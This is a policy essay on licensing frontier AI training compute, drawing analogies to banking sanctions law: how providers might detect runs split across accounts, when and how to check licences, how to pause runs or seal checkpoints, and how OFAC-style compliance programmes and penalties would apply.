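American law makes structuring, such as the shopkeeper's repeated $9,500 deposits, a crime even for someone who earned the cash honestly. In compute structuring, a developer splits one training run across several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. The parts might run one after another, each starting from the weights the last one produced, or run at the same time and exchange updates. A licensing law could copy the banking rule and prohibit splitting a run to avoid the threshold, whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

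A single provider can fairly easily detect a training run split across its own accounts and data centres, because it has the records for all of them. If the run is split between providers, Seferis and Fist think officials could still detect it, as long as the providers identified their customers and reported large jobs to a central body. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, which would keep the number of reports manageable.

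The method starts with a deliberately crude test. A provider measures a job's total operations, its speed, and how fast its machines exchange data. If all three are high, it treats the job as training. If only some are, it marks the job as "potentially training". The suggested level for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold in most US proposals, so that the parts of a split run still show up. The central body then adds up a customer's jobs that follow one another, or that run side by side and exchange a lot of data. If the sum is too large or is growing too quickly, somebody investigates.

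The check on speed is useful because a developer can't avoid it by stopping at 99 percent of the threshold and continuing elsewhere. Seferis and Fist would set the speed that triggers it so low that nobody below that speed could finish a frontier run in less than three or four years. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three years would need about 1,060 of the example chips at full speed, not far from the 750 in the November rule.

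They accept more false alarms in return, arguing that an unnecessary inspection is better than a missed training run. They also assume that inspections will be cheap because so few companies can afford frontier training. That seems optimistic, because the method would flag every large chatbot service, since inference also uses many operations at high speed. Some of the more precise classifiers from 2026 could help by letting inspectors rule out obvious inference first.

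The method also totals jobs by customer, so it faces the same difficulty of finding out which affiliates belong together. And it relies on the parts of a run having to exchange large amounts of data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that new training methods increase the risk of structuring because they need less communication between sites. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut the data exchanged about 500-fold for models of up to one billion parameters. They expect that even a thousandfold reduction would leave noticeable traffic at frontier scale. Their method would fail if developers found a way to train the parts almost independently and combine them at the end.

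For now, the small number of large providers is the best protection. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* makes this point and suggests a government programme through which providers could share information about customers. The protection will weaken as chips get faster, because many more companies will be able to host a tenth of a frontier run once that takes only a few hundred chips for three months.

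### What providers may tell one another

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from liability for doing so if they follow the rules. Sharing is voluntary, so the arrangement's value depends on how many banks use it.

Cloud companies have no equivalent. The think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that they did not even have to share information about their customers with the government.

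Antitrust law is a further obstacle. If rival cloud companies exchanged lists of their largest customers, with the number of chips each rents, they could use the lists to divide up the market or keep prices high. Several of these companies also develop AI models, and they could infer from a competitor's chip usage when its next model was coming and roughly how large it would be. The official guidance that Egan and Heim wanted would have to rule out such uses.

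Providers can avoid most of the problem by reporting to the regulator instead, as with affiliates. They would report a customer number, the dates, the total operations and the speed, but not prices or future bookings. Seferis and Fist similarly suggest using identification numbers instead of names.

A provider may still notice something that doesn't fit a standard report, such as a customer who asks odd questions about reporting limits. A narrow version of section 314(b) could cover these cases by letting one provider contact another about a specific suspicion. Both would have to keep a record, and neither would have any protection if they discussed prices.

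### Whether a training threshold still fits

The 10^26 threshold dates from 2023, when most of the computing behind a new model went into one long run on a huge body of text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, many times. A grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour the better ones.

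Writing those attempts is inference, even though the purpose is training. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each problem and learns only from the best one. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes six:

- Writing ten answers: 10 × 2 = 20
- Learning from one: 6
- Share spent on writing: 20 / 26 ≈ 77 percent

If a law counted only the learning, a run that used 10^26 FLOP in all would count as 2.3 × 10^25 and need no licence. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by including the computing used to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model later. This definition is better, but a compute provider would find it hard to apply. The provider would see long periods of inference with short bursts of training. Some of the disguises that Rahman and Tajdari tested looked like this too, so the provider could easily flag an honest developer.

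Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. This involves no training, so a training threshold does not cover it, however carefully the law defines a run. Ansari argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, and that nobody has produced a comprehensive plan for governing inference. Egan and Heim left inference out of their 2023 scheme, though they thought it might need oversight later.

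Better training methods gradually make a fixed compute threshold less effective. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold almost ninefold, while cheaper chips brought more companies above it. Someone who obtains the weights of a powerful open model can also remove its safeguards with too little computing for any plausible threshold to catch.

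A training compute threshold is still a reasonable way to choose which developers to examine, because new abilities are likely to appear first in models that take a lot of compute to train. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is, so the licensing authority should judge that by testing the model. The authority should also ask developers to report their reinforcement learning separately, since the compute provider can't reliably identify it.

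## When to check a licence and how to stop a run

The obvious time for a bank to check a payment is just before the money moves. An AI developer signs a contract, gets access to the chips and may then use them for months without asking the provider for anything, so there is no equally obvious time to check its licence. A licensing law would therefore have to set when the provider checks and what it does if a licence stops being valid during a run.

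### Four moments for a check

The table uses the developer with 20,000 chips, whose 145-day run reaches the licence threshold of 10^26 FLOP and costs $139 million.

| When the provider checks | What it knows by then | What a refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | Who the customer is, how many chips it wants and for how long | A sale for the provider; time, and perhaps a place in the queue, for the developer |
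| Allocating the cluster | Which chips the customer will get, how they are linked and when the job starts | Up to $960,000 a day until somebody else rents the chips |
| Reaching 10 percent of the threshold, after two weeks | How much computing the customer has used and whether it looks like training | About $14 million of work already done |
| Every day during the run | Whether the licence is still valid | Everything spent so far, up to $139 million |

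A provider can most easily refuse a customer at signing, but a licence check then may be too early. Large customers book chips months ahead, and the regulator could withdraw a licence before the job starts. A new company may not have applied yet, because it may need a signed contract to persuade investors to pay for the run. The provider could sign on condition that the customer has a licence before it gets the chips. The contract should also give the provider the right to pause a job. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers put their own rules on AI development into their terms of service, which they could enforce without waiting for a government order.

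The main check probably belongs at allocation, because nothing has been trained yet and the provider can compare the cluster and the dates with the licence. In the most basic form of enforcement that Heim and colleagues describe, the provider also acts at this point, withholding computing power for a run above the threshold until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained approval.

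Checking the licence at allocation works less well for a customer that already has its chips. A company with a three-year contract for 20,000 chips receives its cluster once. It can then start one training run after another, or switch the chips overnight from running models to training them. Commerce's November rule on data centres deals with a similar problem by applying again when the chips' use changes. A licensing law could treat each new large run as a new allocation, but the provider would have to notice the run or rely on the customer to declare it.

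A check at a set share of the threshold would catch some customers who declare nothing. The check relies on the provider's estimate of the operations used, so it should come early. At 10 percent of the threshold, the developer in the example still has about 130 days of training left, which is plenty of time to clear up a misunderstanding. A refusal at 80 percent would come after the developer had spent $111 million, with only a month of training left.

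Only a repeated check can show that a licence has lapsed or that the regulator has withdrawn it during the run. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. To follow trends in smaller-scale use, Heim and Egan proposed collecting figures every six months on how much computing power each region rents. That interval is short enough to spot a trend but too long for checking licences, because a 90-day training run could start and finish between two reports.

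### Why European banks stopped screening some payments

For instant transfers in euros, banks in the EU have replaced a check on each transaction with a repeated check on the customer. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), usually called the Instant Payments Regulation, requires banks to offer euro transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any time. If the sender's bank has no confirmation after ten seconds, it must immediately return the money to the sender's account.

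According to the regulation's preamble, banks were rejecting flagged instant payments because they had no time to investigate, even though most of the alerts were false. Suppose a woman in Lyon sends an instant payment of €300 to a plumber in Turin whose name resembles one on the EU's sanctions list. Screening software flags the payment, and the bank rejects it because no analyst can compare dates of birth in the ten seconds allowed. The plumber has done nothing wrong, but his next customer's payment may be rejected too.

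Since 9 January 2025, banks that offer instant transfers have had to check their own customers against the EU's asset freezes at least once every calendar day. They must also check immediately whenever a new freeze or a change to an existing one takes effect. While an instant payment is under way, neither bank may check the sender or the recipient against those freezes again, even as a precaution.

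The arrangement works because both banks have the same duty to screen their own customers. The French bank has checked the woman, and the Italian bank has checked the plumber. If the EU adds the plumber to its sanctions list tomorrow, his bank has to freeze any money that reaches his account.

The regulation treats fraud similarly. Before the woman approves the payment, her bank must tell her whether the plumber's name matches the account number she typed. Both checks happen outside the ten seconds in which the money moves.

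The sanctions rule applies only to "certain intra-EU instant credit payments" (Hogan Lovells, *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*), so a dollar payment to Dubai still goes through the usual screening. The rule covers only the EU's asset freezes and its bans on making money available to listed parties. A German bank with a branch in New York may still screen each instant payment against OFAC's list, and the plumber's payment could fail that check if his name resembles an entry. Banks also continue their money-laundering checks.

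A daily customer check can't show that an unlisted customer is paying on behalf of a listed one. Banks must also act immediately on a new listing, but a listed person can send money away in ten seconds, so a bank that takes an hour to update its software may be too late.

EU member states must set a maximum fine of at least 10 percent of annual turnover for banks that neglect the daily check. Banks must also report what share of payments they reject because of sanctions, and the European Commission must evaluate by 9 October 2028 whether the rule prevents needless rejections.

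### A daily check on the licence

A daily licence check suits computing better than a check on each transaction, as in payment screening. A training run consists of an enormous number of operations, none worth checking individually, but the provider has a continuing relationship with the customer. For the 145-day run, the provider would need only 145 automatic searches of the licence register. If the regulator withdrew the licence just after one search, the developer could complete at most another 0.7 percent of the run before the next. The regulator should also notify the provider directly of any withdrawal, so that the provider can act without waiting for the daily check, as EU banks must after a new listing.

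European banks only need to check whether a customer is on the sanctions list. A compute provider would also have to compare the operations a run has used so far with the number its licence allows, because a run can exceed the limit of a valid licence. A French bank can also rely on an Italian bank to check its own customers, because EU law binds both. A cloud firm could rely on a reseller's daily check of its customers only if the law imposed the same duty on the reseller and somebody enforced it.

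A provider has far more time to check than a bank does, and the law should use that time. If the register shows an unexpected result, the provider can call the regulator before stopping the run. During an hour-long call, the developer would complete another 0.03 percent of the run, whereas a mistaken shutdown could delay it by days.

Providers would also need a rule for when the register is offline. It would be safer to let them rely on the last confirmed result for a day or two than to stop every licensed run until the register came back, as a strict default-deny rule would suggest. Otherwise, a hacker who took the register offline could halt frontier training in every country that used it.

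### Pausing, capping and ending a run

Holding, blocking or rejecting a payment works because the money is in only one place. If OFAC lifts the sanction on the arms dealer in the first example, the bank can release the same $50,000, and until then the dealer can't spend it.

Heim and colleagues say a compute provider could slow a job down, reduce the number of chips, switch the job off or close the customer's account. They compare the milder measures with a bank temporarily flagging a payment for review. They rate closing accounts as highly feasible, because providers already have the controls and use them. In 2024 they thought acting against one particular model was harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. So in practice the provider would stop machines. If a customer had three jobs on the same cluster, the provider might have to ask which was which,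 or stop them all.

Pausing a run is the closest equivalent to a bank holding a payment. Developers regularly save checkpoints during training so that they don't have to start again from the beginning when chips fail. A checkpoint contains the model's weights and the other numbers needed to continue. If the provider lets the developer save one before stopping the chips, the run can resume later with almost nothing lost except time.

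A cap lets a run continue within a limit, which is useful when the provider doubts the run's size rather than its legality. For example, if a customer says its model will need only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the provider could agree to stop the run at that point unless the customer produces a licence. Halving the number of chips is less useful against a run with no valid licence, because the run would still finish, only later.

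Closing the account is appropriate when a customer has lied about its identity. The provider must then decide what to do with the customer's files, including any saved model checkpoint. Letting the customer download the checkpoint resembles rejecting a payment, since the property goes back to its owner. Keeping the checkpoint but denying the customer access resembles blocking a payment. Deleting it would destroy something the customer may have a right to, as well as evidence that an investigator might need.

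Unlike money, a checkpoint is something the customer can copy, so shutting off the chips does nothing about a copy that has already left the data centre. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes. Someone could copy them out over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in less than half an hour.

The order in which the provider acts is therefore important. If it warns the customer first, the customer has time to take the model. The same worry lies behind FATF's demand that countries freeze assets "without delay". A provider that had to stop a suspicious run could proceed like this:

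1. Block large transfers out of the cluster.
2. Tell the customer, and allow an hour to save a checkpoint inside the data centre.
3. Stop the chips.
4. Lock the storage that holds the checkpoints.
5. Report to the regulator, and keep the chips reserved until it replies.

Blocking transfers should do little harm to an honest developer, because a training run sends little data to the internet. The provider can carry out all five steps without reading any code. It may also have to do so when its own data look normal because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a government might order a shutdown based on intelligence that the provider never sees.

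### A licence that lapses on day 60

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. At 34 percent of their top speed, the chips would carry out 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the threshold. The regulator has issued a 90-day licence, but the cluster was ready a month late, so the licence expires on day 60 of the run.

A good check at allocation would have prevented this. The provider confirmed that the licence was valid on the first day but didn't compare its end date with the length of the job. It could have let the run start on condition that the developer renewed the licence by, say, day 45.

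The cost of a pause depends mainly on the price of the chips. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), an H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November, which gives:

- Idle chips for one day: 40,000 × 24 × $2.95 ≈ $2.8 million
- Idle chips for a 14-day renewal: about $40 million
- Cost of the run up to day 60: about $170 million
- Cost of the whole run without a pause: about $255 million

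These figures could easily be a fifth too high or too low. One-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and a customer this large would probably pay close to the contract price. In mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53, though actual deals averaged less, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A day of idle chips would cost $2.3 million at $2.35 an hour, or $3.4 million at $3.53.

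The developer could avoid the cost by giving up the cluster during the renewal, but it might not get the cluster back. SemiAnalysis found that chips available at short notice had sold out in early 2026, and that customers who had them refused to give them up. In a market like that, the provider could soon find another tenant, so the developer would probably rather pay for idle chips.

The table compares three responses, assuming the renewal takes 14 days.

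| Response | Cost of idle chips | Training without a licence | Who can use the partly trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | $40 million | None | The developer |
| 14-day grace period | None | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP | The developer |
| Checkpoint under seal | $40 million | None | Nobody, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

#### Immediate stop

Stopping a run at once is the clearest rule, and it gives developers a strong reason to renew on time. But $40 million is a lot to lose over a mistake about dates, and a slow regulator could increase the loss. If the renewal took 30 days, the idle chips would cost $85 million, a third of the run's original cost.

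The developer might also argue that it doesn't need a licence yet. By day 60 it has used only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, and it won't cross the threshold for another 26 days. The law would have to require a valid licence from the first day of any run that the developer plans to take above the threshold. Otherwise a developer could train most of a model without a licence, then stop just short of the threshold.

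#### Grace period

A grace period avoids punishing developers for a harmless delay in renewing a licence, but it has to be short. If a licence lapses with 30 days of training left, a 30-day grace period would let the developer finish the model, so the lapse would have no effect.

The November rule allows existing data centres 90 days, which would cover this entire training run. Morrison Foerster describe a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way. Such periods are reasonable when a government introduces a new requirement, because companies made their plans before it existed. That reason doesn't apply to a developer whose licence is about to expire, because the developer has known the date from the beginning.

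A grace period would be better measured in operations than in days, because faster chips perform more operations in a day. An allowance of 2 percent of the licensed total would give this developer just under two days. The regulator could extend it for anyone who had applied for renewal well before the deadline, so that developers aren't penalised for the regulator's delays. The grace period should never apply when the regulator has withdrawn a licence because the model looks dangerous.

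#### Checkpoint under seal

To seal a model, the provider stops the run, encrypts the latest checkpoint and gives the key to the regulator. The developer still owns the model but can't use it until the licence is valid again. This is the closest equivalent to blocking money, but blocked money earns interest, while a sealed model loses value as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that a competitor starting six months later could match the model with about 58 percent as much computing.

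The seal also fails if the developer has a copy elsewhere. Staff often test checkpoints during training, perhaps by copying them to other machines, and a copy from day 50 would contain five-sixths of the work done by day 60. To make a seal reliable, the licence would have to require from the start that checkpoints stay in approved storage, with a record of every copy. Developers would find this a nuisance, and one intent on breaking the rules could ignore it. The provider could at least check its network records for unusually large transfers.

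The provider should choose between these responses based on why the licence lapsed. For a late renewal with no other warning signs, a grace period of a day or two followed by a pause seems enough. If the regulator has withdrawn the licence over safety or a false identity, the provider should stop the run at once and seal the checkpoint, even though the seal may not be perfect.

The contract should also settle who pays for the idle chips. Some customers will have paid in advance, since Amazon sells blocks of H100 time upfront at about $5.97 per chip-hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). If the developer forgot to renew its licence, it is fair for the developer to bear the cost. If the register was wrong, the developer has a good claim for compensation from the authority that runs it, and the provider should be protected from lawsuits as long as it followed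 the register. Without that protection, a provider facing a claim of $2.8 million a day might wait too long before stopping a dangerous run.

A developer that has kept a copy of the model from a stopped run can also take it to another provider. Finishing the model would take only another 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the threshold, so the job would seem too small to need a licence. The register should therefore keep an entry for every stopped run, including the number of operations already used, and large customers should have to declare whether they are starting from an existing checkpoint. The new provider could then add the earlier training to its own total and ask for the licence before it allocates any chips.

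## OFAC's five-part compliance programme applied to a compute provider

A procedure for stopping a training run is useful only if somebody at the provider will carry it out when a customer worth $139 million objects. Banks face similar pressure. A bank's sanctions compliance programme is the staff, written rules, software and tests that keep it from dealing with forbidden parties. *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments*, a twelve-page document from May 2019, sets out what OFAC expects of such a programme.

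The Framework is guidance, so a bank with no compliance programme breaks no OFAC rule unless it handles a forbidden payment. If it does handle one, OFAC considers the bank's programme, or lack of one, when setting the penalty, and can write parts of the Framework into a settlement. OFAC put 23 compliance commitments into more than half a dozen settlements from December 2018 onwards, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The firms that settled also had to certify annually for five years that they were complying.

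The five components are management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and auditing, and training. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OFAC Issues Compliance Commitments Framework* points out that they closely match the anti-money-laundering programme that American banks must already have. A cloud firm has no such programme and would probably build on its export-control department instead.

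### The five components in a bank and a data centre

#### Management commitment

OFAC wants senior managers to approve the programme, pay for it and give compliance staff enough authority to act on their own. A bank normally has a sanctions officer who reports directly to senior management and can stop a payment without asking the department that earns the fee. OFAC also wants compliance staff to oversee senior managers, and employees to be able to report misconduct without fear of reprisal. Compliance officers at BNP Paribas gave accurate warnings, but the bank's executives could ignore them.

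A compute provider would need a licence officer who can withhold a cluster from any customer. The officer's bonus should not depend on sales, and the sales director could ask the officer to reconsider but could not release the cluster. If the chief executive disagreed with a refusal, the board should decide, and the regulator should receive the officer's reasons. This process would be too cumbersome for ordinary orders, but disputes over a frontier training run should be rare.

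#### Risk assessment

In a risk assessment, a bank works out where it is most likely to deal with a sanctioned party. It looks at its customers, products, intermediaries and countries, and gives each new customer a risk rating. For example, a trading company that ships machine parts through Dubai gets more attention than a pensioner in Ohio.

A provider could start with its clusters, because few can train a model above the licence threshold. At 40 percent of full speed, about 16,000 of the example chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in six months. At full speed, about 6,400 would be enough, so a cautious provider would treat any linked cluster of at least that size as high risk. High-risk customers would include resellers, new companies with no trading history, companies that will not say who funds them, and anyone continuing to train an existing model.

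OFAC expects firms to update their risk assessments when they find violations or buy another company. A compute provider has an equally good reason to update its assessment when it gets new chips, because a much smaller cluster of faster chips can reach the licensing threshold. A provider that defined high-risk clusters by the number of chips would have to change the definition before the new chips arrived.

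#### Internal controls

Internal controls are the written procedures and software that staff use to find, stop, report and record forbidden business. OFAC wants the procedures to be easy to follow and to match what the firm does day to day. At a bank, they would set out who reviews an alert and who may release the flagged payment.

A provider could combine its checks at signing, at allocation and during the run into one procedure, and name a person responsible for each step.

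| Event | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| A large order arrives without a licence number | Sales | Hold the order and ask for the number or a signed declaration |
| The order does not match the register | Licence officer | Withhold the chips and call the regulator the same day |
| A job with no licence passes 10 percent of the threshold | Licence officer | Give the customer two days to explain |
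| The regulator withdraws a licence | Engineer on duty | Block large transfers at once, then stop the run |

When a firm finds a weakness in its controls, OFAC expects it to use a substitute control until it fixes the cause. If a provider's workload classifier failed, for example, staff could call every customer on a high-risk cluster and compare their answers with power and network data.

#### Testing and auditing

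OFAC wants auditors to be independent of the work they check and accountable to senior management. The firm must act immediately on a bad audit result. A bank's auditor might run misspelled versions of names on the SDN list through the screening software, then read a sample of old alerts to see whether analysts wrongly dismissed any.

An auditor could test a compute provider with planted cases, which are realistic orders that the provider should refuse or question. The regulator would supply dummy licences, and the staff handling the orders would not know about the test.

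| Planted order | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Licence number that the regulator withdrew the day before | Refuse |
| Valid licence number belonging to another company | Refuse |
| Licence that expires on day 60 of a 90-day job | Require a renewal before day 60 |
| Reseller's order for 10,000 chips, with no end customer named | Hold the order |
| Training job that the customer has declared as inference | Notice the training and ask for a licence |
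| Small university job that needs no licence | Serve without delay |

The university's order is there because a provider that refused everybody would otherwise get a perfect score.

A few planted test orders are weak evidence that a provider's screening works. If a provider catches 90 percent of bad orders, its chance of catching all of n independent test orders is 0.9^n, or about 4.7 percent for 29 orders. A provider that catches all 29 therefore probably has a detection rate above 90 percent. To show with similar confidence that its rate is above 99 percent, it would have to catch all of 299 orders. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of evasion the auditor had thought of.

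Most planted orders would cost very little, because the auditor could cancel them before the chips started running. But to test whether the provider recognises hidden training, the auditor would have to run some. Renting 1,000 of the example chips for a day would cost $48,000 and use about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far too little to trigger an alarm set at 10 percent of the threshold. Using enough computation to trigger it would cost about $14 million. The auditor could instead have an engineer lower the alarm level for the test account, without telling the people who respond to alarms.

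#### Training

OFAC recommends training staff at least once a year, adapting the content to each job and testing what they have learned. For example, a bank clerk who handles trade documents needs to recognise a suspicious shipping route, while a branch cashier may need only the basics.

At a compute provider, salespeople would learn not to promise chips before the licence check, and the staff who assign clusters would learn to compare a licence's dates with the job's. Night-shift engineers would need to practise stopping a run, ideally with a dummy job during their shift. OFAC also suggests training business partners where appropriate, which for a cloud firm would include resellers.

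Training prevents mistakes but does much less to stop deliberate evasion. The Microsoft employees in Russia who placed orders under a false name presumably knew that the real name would not pass screening.

### The root causes of violations

OFAC ends the Framework with ten root causes of violations, drawn from its own enforcement cases. The table sorts them by whether they would recur under a training licence law.

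| OFAC's root cause | Would it recur? | Example in computing |
|---|---|---|
| No formal programme | Yes | Each salesperson decides whether to ask for a licence |
| Misunderstanding the rules | Yes | Staff treat reinforcement learning as inference |
| Helping foreign offices do forbidden business | Yes | An American office refuses a job and refers it to an overseas subsidiary |
| Re-exporting American goods to sanctioned parties | Partly | A buyer moves chips to a country with no licence law |
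| Sending forbidden business through American banks | No | None |
| Faulty screening software | Mostly | The provider's copy of the register is out of date |
| Poor checks on customers | Yes | The provider misses the funder behind a start-up |
| Scattered compliance staff | Yes | Two regional offices each approve half of one run |
| Unusual payment or business practices | Yes | An unknown third party pays for the chips in advance |
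| Individual employees | Yes | A manager splits an order to keep it below a reporting limit |

The cause of violations that would disappear for compute providers is the routing of dollar payments through US banks. A European company can break US sanctions by selling European goods to Iran if the payment passes through a bank in New York. A training run isn't routed through a third country in this way. It does need chips, often American ones, but export law already covers those separately.

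Software faults would be somewhat rarer, because searching for an exact licence number does not depend on spelling. OFAC mentions filters that missed the alternative spellings "Kuba" for Cuba and "Soudan" for Sudan.

The list can include only the causes of violations that OFAC discovered, and OFAC describes it as incomplete. A version for compute providers would need at least one more cause, underestimating the size of a training run.

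### Stricter rules in New York and for stablecoins

New York's Department of Financial Services made some of this compulsory in June 2016, three years before the Framework, by adopting a regulation called Part 504. Banks it supervises must have a filtering programme "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016). They must test the programme end to end before and after putting it into use. Under the regulation's text, available on Justia, the tests cover the input data, matching logic, cut-off settings and results, where relevant.

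Standard Chartered's *New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017) explains that the bank's board or senior officers must also certify each year that they have taken all necessary steps to confirm that the bank complies. Signing gives them a personal reason to ask whether the filter works. A licensing law could require a provider's board to sign a similar statement and attach the results of the year's planted cases.

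The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar) to maintain an effective sanctions compliance programme. It is the first federal law to explicitly require such a programme, according to FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), the proposed rule that would implement the requirement. The rule would make the Framework's five components compulsory for stablecoin issuers, but each issuer could adapt them to its size and complexity.

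OFAC could fine an issuer up to $100,000 a day for a material breach of this duty, and up to another $100,000 a day if the issuer knew or should have known about the breach. *OFAC Details Sanctions Compliance Expectations for the Stablecoin Industry* (2026), from the law-firm blog Subject to Inquiry, explains that the fines would apply even if no sanctioned party had ever used the issuer's tokens. This approach would suit training licences, because a regulator could penalise a provider for a faulty licence check before an unlicensed developer exploited the flaw.

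The Act also lets a company issue stablecoins only if it has the technology to obey a lawful order to freeze or destroy them. A licensing law could similarly let a provider host training runs above the threshold only after it has shown that it can stop a run and seal the checkpoint. A stablecoin issuer must be able to control tokens even after they have passed to people it never dealt with. A cloud firm is in a similar position when a reseller's customer uses its chips.

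Most of this is not yet in force. Regulators missed the July 2026 deadline to finish the rules under the GENIUS Act (The Block, *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, completed its main rule in October but left sanctions and money laundering for later (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). In June it had proposed separate standards on both for the issuers it supervises (OCC, *GENIUS Act*, 2026).

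As of early December 2026, OFAC does not appear to have issued its own final rule. It has proposed that the rule take effect twelve months after it is issued. The Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, so issuers will probably spend at least ten months under a general duty to have an effective programme before OFAC's more detailed requirements apply to them.

### Paperwork and results

Critics can fairly object that compliance programmes reward paperwork. An examiner can count policies, committee meetings and completed training courses much more easily than missed payments, and the Framework sets no minimum detection rate. Starling Bank had a policy of screening against the full British list, but its software checked 39 of the 3,088 names. OFAC acknowledges in its list of root causes that employees abroad have broken sanctions even though the American parent company had a "fulsome" programme.

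OFAC judges a compliance programme after a violation, when it can see how the programme performed. It considers whether the programme was adequate as well as whether it existed, so unused policies should earn a bank little credit, which gives the bank a reason to care about results.

This reply is less persuasive for training licences. A large bank handles so many payments that it will probably make some mistakes, which OFAC can then examine. If developers attempted only a few unlicensed runs a year, most providers would never have a violation to examine, and a useless programme could appear to work for a decade. Judging the programme after a dangerous model exists would also be too late, because a single missed run could matter a great deal, whereas a bank's missed payment is usually one of many.

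New York's rule and the stablecoin proposal deal with the timing by imposing duties before anything goes wrong, but certification also creates paperwork. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) emphasises effectiveness in the money-laundering half of the proposal. If an issuer had set up a proper programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it. This should discourage issuers from producing documents merely to protect themselves from trivial complaints, but it could also let them neglect small faults that would grow into large ones.

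For compute providers, planted test orders would answer the objection better than either approach. The regulator could publish how many test orders each provider caught and how many honest customers it delayed, and base its inspections on those figures. A provider might still learn to recognise the tests, so the auditor would have to keep changing them.

### Providers that train their own models

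Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so under a licensing law it would be checking itself. An internal training run may have no sales contract or invoice to trigger the licence check. The provider could fix this by treating any large internal request for compute as an order that needs its own account, a signed declaration and a search of the licence register before the chips start running.

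The conflict of interest is harder to fix. A provider that refuses an outside customer loses one sale, but if it refuses its own researchers, it could delay its most important product while competitors catch up. The licence officer and the head of research may also report to the same chief executive.

FinCEN and OFAC would let stablecoin issuers use sufficiently independent internal auditors. But OFAC has found that internal audits can lack independence, expertise and resources, and that external audits are often more effective. A licensing law should therefore require outside audits of the AI training a provider does itself. The regulator should choose the auditor, or at least approve the choice, because an auditor who depends on the provider for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

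The auditor would also need evidence the provider cannot alter, such as independent measurements of electricity use. Since only a few companies both run very large data centres and train frontier models, the regulator could check their licences itself. Each of these companies would then need the regulator's confirmation before starting a large run, and its licence officer would mainly check outside customers.

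Some of a compute provider's customers compete with its own researchers and need protection from it. The provider could delay a rival's run by raising unnecessary questions about its licence. A two-week hold on 20,000 reserved chips would cost the rival about $13 million if it had to keep paying for them. The compliance staff would also learn about the rival's plans, and the law should bar them from telling the provider's researchers. The provider should record every hold and the reason for it, and the regulator could compare rivals' waiting times with those of the provider's own teams.

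## Penalties for lapses and how they are calculated

Banks pay for compliance programmes partly because a lapse can be expensive. OFAC publishes its method for working out the penalty.

### Liability without knowledge

US sanctions law imposes strict civil liability, so OFAC does not have to prove that a bank knew what it was doing, or even that it was careless. If the New York bank's software misses the arms dealer because the payment message spells his name unusually, the bank breaks the law when it passes on the money. A criminal conviction, however, requires that the person acted "willfully" under the rules CustomsMobile reproduces for one sanctions programme, and can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

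The main argument for strict liability is that a firm could otherwise protect itself by not checking. When OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) were in draft, one commenter asked the agency to stop considering what a firm had "reason to know". OFAC refused, saying this would encourage wilful blindness. It also refused to promise that firms with a reasonable compliance programme would never be held responsible for "rogue employees".

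A careful bank can be punished for a mistake that no sensible precaution would have prevented, because what it knew doesn't affect whether it broke the law. But its knowledge has a large effect on the penalty, because OFAC has discretion over how to respond. OFAC can close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, or formally find a violation without imposing a fine.

OFAC can also penalise a bank long after the payment. In April 2024 Congress extended OFAC's time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, and since March 2025 firms have had to keep their sanctions records for ten years. A compute provider could meet a similar duty fairly cheaply. Nine readings a second from each of 20,000 chips, as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, would take up about 9 terabytes over a 145-day run at four bytes per reading.

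### The four base amounts

OFAC first decides whether a case is egregious, meaning particularly serious, and whether the firm reported it voluntarily. It uses these two findings to set a base penalty for each violation.

| | Firm reported it | Firm did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | Amount from a fixed schedule, up to $377,700 |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | The statutory maximum |

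OFAC judges whether a case is egregious mainly by whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and how much its managers knew. It also considers the harm to the aims of the sanctions and the firm's size and experience.

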